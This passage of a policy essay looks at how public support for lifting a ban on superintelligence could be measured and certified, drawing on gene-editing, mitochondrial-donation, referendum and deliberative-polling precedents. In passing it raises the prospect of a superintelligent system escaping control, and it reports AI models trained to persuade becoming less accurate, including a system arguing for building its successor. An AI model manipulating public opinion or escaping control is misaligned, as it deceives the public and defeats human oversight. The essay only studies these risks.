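The condition closest in wording to the *Statement on Superintelligence* comes from the first International Summit on Human Gene Editing, where scientists, lawyers and ethicists met in Washington in December 2015. The organising committee considered germline editing, which changes the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the resulting children can pass the changes on. It declared that using germline editing in patients would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. As in the superintelligence statement, there was both a scientific condition and a public one, and the committee did not define the second.

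Attempts to define "broad societal consensus" on heritable genome editing moved away from counting supporters. Françoise Baylis, a philosopher on the organising committee, argued in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017) for treating consensus as a way of making decisions together, which does not require everyone to agree. In 2019 Baylis, the geneticist Eric Lander and others proposed a moratorium in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. A country that wanted to allow a particular use would first have to announce it, discuss it with other countries for perhaps two years, and establish that its own society broadly agreed. Broad agreement meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and national authorities would judge whether it existed. In 2020 the political scientist John Dryzek and colleagues suggested a global assembly of at least 100 ordinary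 citizens, who would hear evidence and deliberate before giving their views.

Sceptics objected that consensus of this kind can't be measured. People who believe that an embryo has the moral status of a child are unlikely ever to agree with people who don't, so the condition might amount to a permanent ban. The condition also left open whether "societal" referred to one country or to the world. A survey could not have settled whether consensus existed, because answers depend heavily on the use described. When Pew asked Americans in 2018 about changing a baby's genes, 72% accepted it to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19% accepted it to make the baby more intelligent. Pew also found that 65% thought changing a baby's genes would go too far if developing the treatment required testing on human embryos, which it almost certainly would.

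The condition was also not binding. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. No public body had found a consensus, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for illegal medical practice. The second summit opened in Hong Kong days after the news broke. Its organisers condemned the experiment, but their closing statement no longer required consensus. They asked instead for independent oversight, a compelling medical need and attention to effects on society, and called for a path towards clinical trials. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers called germline editing "unacceptable at this time" and described public discussion as important for deciding whether anyone should use it.

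Discussion is easier to arrange than consensus, but it doesn't give the public a veto. Within three years, the organisers of the summits had dropped the demand for agreement, and no one had tried to show whether the public agreed. The public-support condition for superintelligence could be weakened in the same way if its supporters leave it undefined.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

While geneticists debated consensus in general, Britain had already allowed one narrow form of inherited genetic change, called mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own. Mothers with faulty mitochondria can pass severe diseases on to their children. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, so the child inherits a small amount of DNA from the donor.

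The government asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics, to find out what the public thought. In 2012 the authority commissioned a representative survey of nearly 1,000 people and held workshops in which small groups learned about the technique before discussing it. It also ran public meetings, a focus group for patients, and a consultation that anyone could answer. In March 2013 it told the government there was broad support for allowing the treatment, as long as it was safe enough and well regulated.

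The open consultation had been more hostile than the survey, and this happened again when the health department consulted on draft regulations in 2014. Of about 1,850 responses, about 1,150 opposed the change and about 700 supported it. Ministers took the objections into account but did not treat the number of objectors as an estimate of public opinion. This was right, because religious groups and other campaigners had good reason to encourage their members to write. Opponents could still complain that the government had invited responses and then discounted most of them. Announcing beforehand what each method was for would have weakened that complaint.

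Parliament made the final decision in February 2015, when members voted without instructions from their parties and approved the regulations by 382 to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords. By then, expert panels had reviewed the safety evidence three times. The authority still has to approve each patient. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. Nobody had set a threshold for public support. The survey and workshops informed elected politicians, who could be voted out if they had misjudged public opinion.

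### Differences in scale and reversibility

| Case | What had to be shown | Evidence | Who judges | How often | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | A majority for a united Ireland "appears likely" | Elections, polls and anything else relevant, then a referendum | Secretary of State, then voters | Assessment at any time, at least seven years between referendums | No border poll since 1973 |
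| Clarity Act | A clear majority on a clear question | A referendum | House of Commons | No minimum gap in the act | Never applied to a Quebec referendum |
| UK nuclear waste | A willing host community | Referendum, consultation or polling | Partnership chooses the method, councils the time | Once per community | No test held yet |
| Ignace | "Compelling" willingness | A community vote and a report on local opinion | Township council | Once | 77% in favour, site chosen |
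| Germline editing | "Broad societal consensus" | Never specified | Nobody named | Later summits revisited the question | Organisers dropped the condition in 2018 |
| Mitochondrial donation | No formal test | Survey, workshops, meetings and open consultation | Parliament, advised by the regulator | One review before the vote | Legal since 2015 |

Most of these procedures covered people living within a defined boundary, and no such boundary exists for superintelligence. Ignace could invite every resident to vote, and Northern Ireland has about 1.9 million people under one electoral law. Even then, people just outside the boundary complained that the decision affected them.

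The decisions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A waste facility takes years to plan and build, and regulators can refuse it after residents have agreed. Britain could stop licensing mitochondrial donation at any time, and the consequences would be limited to a small number of families. Secession is harder to reverse, but a country that regretted it could negotiate a new union. Edited genes can pass to later generations, which is one reason the 2015 summit set such a demanding condition, but the changes would spread slowly and only through descendants.

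British doctors could treat a few patients, follow the children and report the results before anyone expanded the programme. Developers can test weaker AI systems in a similar way, but if the first superintelligent system could escape control, as the signatories fear, the public would have to decide without a small trial of superintelligence itself.

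## Who would certify the result

If people can't try superintelligence before they accept it, much depends on who announces that they have accepted it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't say who that would be. The Sanders and Casar bill doesn't need a certifier because its ban would be permanent. In the sponsors' release, as Common Dreams printed it, Sanders leaves the safety rules to scientists and assigns nobody to judge public opinion. No well-known proposal seems to name a certifier for the public-support condition. The closest are proposals for citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot, but most of these would have the assembly set the pace of AI development or write principles for it, not rule on whether a survey has reached a threshold.

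### Four jobs and how to abuse them

Measuring and certifying public support involves four jobs: writing the support question, collecting the answers, checking the protocol and whether the organisers followed it, and declaring the result. One body could do all four, but a body with a stake in superintelligence could do damage in any of them.

A biased question-writer has a lot of latitude. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Some of the 22-point range must come from differences in dates and samples, but a company or a campaign could still study such polls and choose a wording from whichever end of the range it preferred. Governments have preferences too, as the critics of Eurobarometer's sponsor complained.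 According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), President Trump had already told government departments to call AI "super intelligence" when he threatened in late November 2026 to have the Securities and Exchange Commission make the name mandatory.

Whoever collects the data can bias the result without changing any answers. Suppose support is 70% in half the country and 50% in the other half, so national support is 60%. If interviewers try harder to get interviews in the more favourable half, and that half supplies 60% of them, the survey shows 62%. Weighting corrects this only if analysts weight on the characteristic that separates the two halves.

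Checking is less reliable when the checker depends on the people being checked. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for advising it. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding large debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. A polling expert who reviewed a protocol for an AI company and hoped for more work from that company would be in a similar position.

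Florida's secretary of state, Katherine Harris, was responsible for declaring the result in 2000, when George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes. She was also a co-chair of his campaign there. Much of the dispute was about whether she had to accept late recounts, which the law left partly to her discretion. A certifier without discretion would have less power to abuse. If the registered computer program prints "met" or "not met", the law could require someone to announce that output within a week, and a court could order the announcement if nobody made it.

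Separating the jobs makes each abuse harder, but it also gives more bodies the power to delay the result. If four bodies each had an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all four did would be 66%. Opponents of superintelligence could exploit this because the prohibition stays in force during any delay. Each body therefore needs a deadline and a named substitute.

Frazier's proposed council of 100 citizens would share the work with other groups. AI companies, research groups and anyone with 100,000 signatures could submit a constitution for AI models. The council would select three, and the federal centre that tests AI models would evaluate them but have no vote. However, industry experts would help write the council's three-month briefing, and the centre would help vet it. Kornbluh points out that the centre has changed its name twice and still belongs to the Commerce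 Department. Neither the council's information nor its technical advice would therefore be fully independent.

### Seven candidates

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that any structure for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable. The sample has to be representative of the public, but the certifier doesn't, just as an election official doesn't need to resemble the voters. Independence, competence and the legal authority to make the declaration official are more useful in a certifier, along with a way for the losing side to appeal.

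| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Legal authority | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National statistical office | Strong by custom, often weaker in law | Excellent at sampling, less practised with opinion questions | Can run surveys, but needs a new law to give the result any effect | Courts, on procedure |
| Electoral commission | Good in Britain, partisan in the United States | Campaign money and, in Britain, question wording | Over elections, and referendums in some countries | Courts |
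| Legislature | Partisan | Relies on advisers | Can change the prohibition itself | Voters, and courts on constitutional grounds |
| Minister subject to courts | Partisan | Relies on officials | Whatever the law grants | Courts, which usually defer on political judgements |
| Professional polling body | Free of government, though members sell polls to interested clients | Strongest on survey methods | None | Internal complaints |
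| International scientific body | Free of any one government | Strong on AI, weak on public opinion | None within a country | None unless a treaty creates one |
| Citizens' assembly | Members have no career at stake, but depend on the organisers | Depends on the briefing | Usually advisory | None unless a law creates one |

Britain's Electoral Commission comes closest to having the right experience. It tests referendum questions and regulates campaign spending, and its chair is responsible for declaring the result of a national referendum. Local officials count the votes, and campaigners from both sides can watch. A survey has no count for them to watch, so checking the result would have to rely on published code and sealed answers instead.

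The American equivalent, the Federal Election Commission, would be a poor choice. It has six seats, at most three of which can go to one party, and it needs four votes to act. Trump dismissed one of its Democratic members in February 2025, and by May it had too few members to decide anything, so it could not have certified a survey that month.

An international scientific body would have public goodwill, since Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll ranked international scientific organisations first when asked who should determine the course of advanced AI. The United Nations (UN) already has a scientific panel on AI, made up of 40 researchers. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, says all 193 member states established the panel by resolution and it published its first assessment in July 2026. The United States had voted against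 the list of its members in February. Such a panel could rule on the scientific condition, but its members study AI, not public opinion. A panel that had just declared superintelligence safe might also be reluctant to find that the public disagreed.

A legislature or minister can act on a finding but has political reasons to prefer a particular result. Canada's House of Commons and the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland both have some freedom to decide what counts as enough support. A professional polling body would be most useful for checking the protocol. It could suggest reviewers, let both companies and campaigns challenge them, and leave the announcement to someone with legal authority.

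Any appeal would need narrow grounds, or the losing side would use it to repeat its case against the result. British election law offers a model. A voter or losing candidate has 21 days to challenge a parliamentary result, and a mistake by officials doesn't overturn it if they substantially followed the rules and the mistake didn't affect the outcome. Under the same test, an error that moved support from 68% to 67% would not matter if certification required 65.4%. The prohibition would have to stay in force during the appeal, since a company could otherwise do irreversible work before the judges ruled.

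### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs in total. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as late survey answers arrive from employers. Trump called the figures rigged, without giving evidence, and dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

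The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer in January 2024 by 86 votes to 8. By law a commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed", and the president doesn't have to give a reason. Her fixed term therefore didn't protect her from the president, the person most likely to object to her figures.

The figures were better protected, because career staff calculate them and the commissioner sees them only when they are final. In September, under an acting commissioner, the bureau reported just 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a loss of 13,000. Trump's choice to replace McEntarfer was E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September.

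A support survey would put a statistical office under more pressure than the employment figures do. Economists can compare the employment figures with tax records, unemployment claims and private payroll data, so manipulation would probably show within about a year. No comparable records exist for opinions about superintelligence. A president who wants to "encourage" superintelligence could also dismiss the head of the office before publication, when nobody outside the office could prove what the result would have been.

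Congress could require a good reason for dismissal, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has struck down that kind of protection for the heads of two federal agencies. It would be safer to require a custodian outside the government to hold the sealed answers and release them at a fixed time, because dismissing an official would then achieve little. On the evidence of 2025, an American statistical office could collect the data, but the declaration shouldn't depend on its director.

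### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

A national certifier, however well protected, may not convince other countries. If the United States announced that its public now supported superintelligence, China might see the announcement as a pretext for resuming the race. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, address a similar problem of trust in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

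Landemore and Tang's essay, published in September 2026, starts from the public agreement between Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk that AI development should slow down. They say the race continues anyway because the companies are racing each other, and so are the American and Chinese governments. The fear that China will win is the main American argument against binding rules, so ending the international race would also remove the companies' best excuse.

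The essay compares both races to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau that game theorists use. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. No hunter prefers the hare, and they chase it only when they doubt that the others will stay.

Whether a company should slow down depends on how much it trusts its rivals to do the same. To use invented numbers, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If the company believes its rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 10*q* on average, which is better than racing when *q* is above 60%. With five rivals who all have to cooperate, 90% confidence in each isn't quite enough, because the chance that all five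 slow down is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. Verification has begun, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust the findings, and a rival government has even less. An assembly that owed nothing to either side might be easier to believe.

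The argument works only if the race is a stag hunt. According to Hendrix, Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". If racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 12 to him and a shared slowdown is worth 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and he should race even if he is certain that China will slow down. A witness can't change what a government wants, only correct its mistaken beliefs about what China is doing.

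It would also be hard to keep the members independent. In an assembly of 1,000 people with seats in proportion to population, roughly 170 would go to China and about 40 to the United States. Chinese members might fear the consequences of disagreeing with their government, and the US government would surely point this out if it disliked a decision. American members could face other pressures, such as job offers from AI companies. An assembly could reduce both risks by voting in secret and hiding members' names until it had finished, though outsiders would find it harder to trust members they couldn't identify.

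Work on global assemblies has started, though none of it gives an assembly authority over a company. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, argued for involving citizens chosen by lottery in decisions about AI. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described a permanent assembly being set up with climate change as its first subject. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI calls for global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance and has published recommendations for the UN's next meeting on the subject.

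### Landemore's plan for a worldwide consultation

In August 2026 Landemore had published a different plan under her own name, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It would begin with chatbots asking hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, with separate results for each region. Groups of people would then discuss and correct the draft online, helped by AI facilitators. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly convened by the UN could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

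The plan relies on AI companies because they already have the audience. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Landemore also cites smaller trials, including one in which Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week.

This consultation would be a poor test of support for superintelligence. Companies that want to build it would ask the questions and process the answers, and people who avoid chatbots would be missing. Landemore admits that an unrepresentative group would give the draft limited legitimacy, but points out that the earliest democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That defence suits a constitution, which people can amend, but not permission to build something that may be impossible to recall.

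Landemore also acknowledges that the models could distort what people tell them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. The final text would have no legal force, whereas a certifier for the public-support condition needs legal authority. The text would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cite and often violate, although countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or AI chips.

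A single assembly might also do harm if people treated its view as final. The Effective Altruism Forum post *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* describes a hypothetical assembly in the early 1970s that judged air pollution urgent and climate change a distant problem. Politicians could have cited that judgment for decades. An assembly's verdict on superintelligence would need an expiry date, as a survey's would.

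### Deliberative polling

A deliberative poll would fit more easily into a certification than an assembly would, because it produces percentages, while an assembly usually tries to agree on recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample, invite some of the respondents to a meeting, and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants talk in small groups, agree on questions for experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the original survey again. A control group that doesn't attend shows how much opinion would have changed without the meeting.

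The case for deliberative polling is that an ordinary survey may measure very little when the subject is unfamiliar. *Deliberative Polling* (qfrerichs, 2019) cites an early survey in which 38% to 40% of respondents had no opinion on AI development or neither supported nor opposed it, even after reading some information. The post recommends deliberative polls to find out what people would think of human-level AI if they understood it. AI is far more familiar now, but many people have probably still not thought about whether anyone should build superintelligence.

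In 2017 South Korea used a deliberative poll to decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors. The government of President Moon Jae-in, who opposed nuclear power, appointed a commission to run the poll and promised to respect the outcome. In the opening survey about 37% wanted to complete the reactors, 28% wanted to stop, and 36% were undecided. Of the 471 citizens who voted after a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% favoured completion, and Moon accepted the result.

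The commission that ran the Korean poll had no power over the final decision, and the president, who did, had committed to following the result before he saw the votes. This separation probably helped both sides accept the result. But the reactors were a smaller matter than superintelligence, and a later government could close them.

One objection to deliberative polls is that people who have studied a subject for a month no longer represent a public that hasn't. If an ordinary survey finds 45% support for building superintelligence and a deliberative poll finds 66%, the 66% estimates what the public would think after the same month of study, which nobody is going to give 260 million American adults. Supporters of the method answer that informed consent is worth more than uninformed consent, as in medicine. But a doctor can't substitute the consent of a well-briefed sample of similar patients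 for the patient's own.

The briefing also gives power to whoever writes it. At Meta, Kris Rose helped build a programme of public deliberation with Stanford University. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) says the programme has grown into a consortium that asks people around the world how AI companies should design their products. Companies can learn a lot from such exercises, but if the same companies paid for a deliberative poll on whether to build superintelligence, critics would want to know who chose the experts.

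A further weakness is that few people take part. In autumn 2026 a lottery chose 56 New Hampshire residents to discuss housing for three days, and they produced six proposals that each had at least 70% support. Wilkinson's *When a Lottery Beat the Legislature* contrasts this with years of failure in the state legislature. Even if the 56 were a perfect random sample, the margin of error on 70% would be 12 percentage points. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could make results more representative by letting tens of thousands of people deliberate. More participants would reduce the error from chance, but the sample would still be skewed if mainly keen or retired people accepted the invitation.

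Some critics object to giving a chosen group such power. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* accuses Landemore, who wants lotteries to replace elections, of trying to save democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". In a debate with her, summarised in Wisdom of Crowds' *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, the writer Osita Nwanevu argued that many political conflicts are about values and that expert information can't settle them. Whether humanity should build something more capable than itself is partly such a conflict, but this doesn't prevent certification, because a certifier only has to count people's views, not reconcile them.

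A deliberative poll would be a sensible check on the ordinary survey. If support reached the threshold in the survey but fell well below half once people had heard both sides, the certifier would have good reason to doubt that public support was strong. If it fell by only a few points, the objection that the public is ignorant would be weaker. An assembly could also review the whole procedure afterwards, a task that *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes as suitable for ordinary citizens.

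### A verdict or a trigger

A survey result could end the prohibition by itself, or it could require a legislature or the voters to decide. Letting the poll decide is quick and leaves politicians little chance to interfere. But it also gives an irreversible decision to a few thousand unelected people, based on a measurement that could be wrong by 6 points. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, regards polls as only broad indications of how the public may judge different proposals.

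A further vote by the legislature would catch some of the survey's errors. Suppose the survey has a 5% chance of passing when true support is exactly 60%, and the legislature would approve one in four of these false passes. The chance of ending the prohibition by mistake then falls to 1.25%. Legislators could also consider facts that the percentage doesn't show, such as whether nearly all the support came from one party. In New Hampshire, for example, a panel of 12 legislators will decide which of the residents' proposals become bills in January 2027.

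The weakness of a trigger is that politicians can ignore it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains why AI laws are hard to pass in the United States. A bill normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House of Representatives. After the midterms the Democrats had 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Wiblin says four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but he still expects a strong bill to struggle. The same voting rules would make an existing prohibition hard to repeal, because 41 senators could keep it in force however many people supported superintelligence.

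The law that created the prohibition could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a vote within, say, 60 days of a certified result, with limited debate and only a simple majority needed to pass. Congress already uses such a procedure for resolutions that cancel federal regulations. It could change its own rules later, but it would have to do so openly.

A referendum would let everyone take part and leave politicians less room to obstruct. The United States has never held a national one, and making the result binding would probably require a constitutional amendment. A referendum also brings back the problems of turnout and a long, expensive campaign. Even so, for a decision this large, it seems better for certified public support to trigger a vote than to settle the question. This also makes the certifier's job easier, because an official who only announces that a vote is due is a less tempting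 target than one whose announcement allows superintelligence to be built.

### Money and sponsored polls

Both sides will try to change people's minds before a deciding survey, and the 2026 midterms gave some idea of how much money is available. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards and is unrelated to the London polling firm. The AI industry therefore funded both sides, although neither side's candidates were campaigning on a threshold for public support.

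Alex Bores, one of the industry's main targets, lost his race for a New York seat in Congress and then started an organisation that commissioned its own poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide the future of AI development, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley". If the question offered that contrast, the result is unsurprising, since few people would choose the billionaires. AI also came last on a list of 13 issues these voters cared about.

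Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voters' backlash in November. Voters may have come to care more after September, or he may be overestimating the importance of an issue his podcast covers. If the poll was right and most people rarely think about AI, their opinions on it are probably easier to change than their opinions on abortion or taxes. A certifier should then expect advertising to work better than it does in elections.

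### AI persuasion

AI companies can also persuade people through conversations with their models, a method earlier industries lacked. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes these conversations persuasive. About 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their views moved. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. About 40% of the effect remained a month later. The effect may be smaller outside an experiment, where people haven't agreed to pay attention and can close the window.

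It would still take a large campaign to change the result of a deciding survey. To raise support from 60% to the 65.4% that the total-error rule requires, a campaign that reached half of all opponents would have to convert 27% of those it reached. But a company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of weekly users could reach them at little cost. A popular chatbot whose answers about superintelligence were slightly too optimistic could also shift opinion for years, even if nobody intended it.

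If most of the effect fades within a month, a campaign is most useful in the weeks just before the interviews. Keeping the survey's starting date secret would make such a campaign expensive, because it would have to run for the whole period in which the survey might begin.

### Rules for campaigns

Britain limits spending before referendums. In 2016 each of the two official campaigns on European Union membership could spend up to £7 million, and for the last 28 days the government could publish almost nothing about the question. Vote Leave exceeded its limit by nearly £500,000. Two years after the vote, the Electoral Commission fined it £61,000, but the result stood. A fine of that size wouldn't deter a company that expected to earn billions.

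An American certifier couldn't set such a limit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that companies have a right to spend on referendum campaigns, and in 2010 it gave them similar freedom in elections. The Court has generally allowed disclosure rules, so Congress could require everyone who spends above a certain amount to publish the sums and donors within days. Congress could also require sponsors to register their polls before fieldwork, though someone would probably challenge that in court.

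The government can restrict its own speech more easily than a company's. A law could bar federal agencies from advertising for or against superintelligence during the survey. It couldn't silence the president, who would presumably keep speaking about the subject.

The most useful new rule might be one that requires monitoring chatbots. During the campaign, the certifier could put the same 200 questions about superintelligence to every major chatbot each week and publish the answers. Companies that wanted permission to build would have to give the certifier the same version that the public used. The published answers would show if a chatbot became noticeably more favourable to superintelligence in the month before the survey, so the certifier wouldn't need to decide in every case what a neutral answer was.

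### Whether persuasion invalidates support

Persuasion is a normal part of politics, and many people hold their opinions because somebody persuaded them. If a company spent $100 million on honest arguments and 66% of the public then supported superintelligence, their support would be genuine. Discounting their answers because of who paid for the campaign would mean treating them as unable to judge an argument. Opponents would be campaigning too, and nobody suggests discounting the answers of people frightened by Geoffrey Hinton's warnings.

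AI persuasion may still differ from advertising in ways that matter for consent. A person who watches an advertisement knows that somebody paid for it, while someone who asks a chatbot for neutral information may not realise that it is arguing for a position. The builders of superintelligence might also use their most capable system to argue for building its successor. Voters would then give permission partly because of the abilities they had been asked to judge.

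Courts have sometimes overturned votes because of misleading information. In 2019 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled a 2016 national referendum on taxing married couples. The government had told voters that 80,000 working couples paid more tax than unmarried ones, when the number was about 454,000, and the proposal had lost narrowly, with 49.2% of the vote. A certifier could apply a similar test and set aside a survey only if an official body or an applicant had seriously misled the public and the result was close enough that this could have changed it.

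That test would miss persuasion that was one-sided but not false. To catch it, the organisers could re-interview a random part of the sample three months later, without telling anyone in advance who would be chosen. If support had fallen from 66% to 58%, a burst of campaigning would be a likely explanation, and a legislature that had not yet voted could take that into account.
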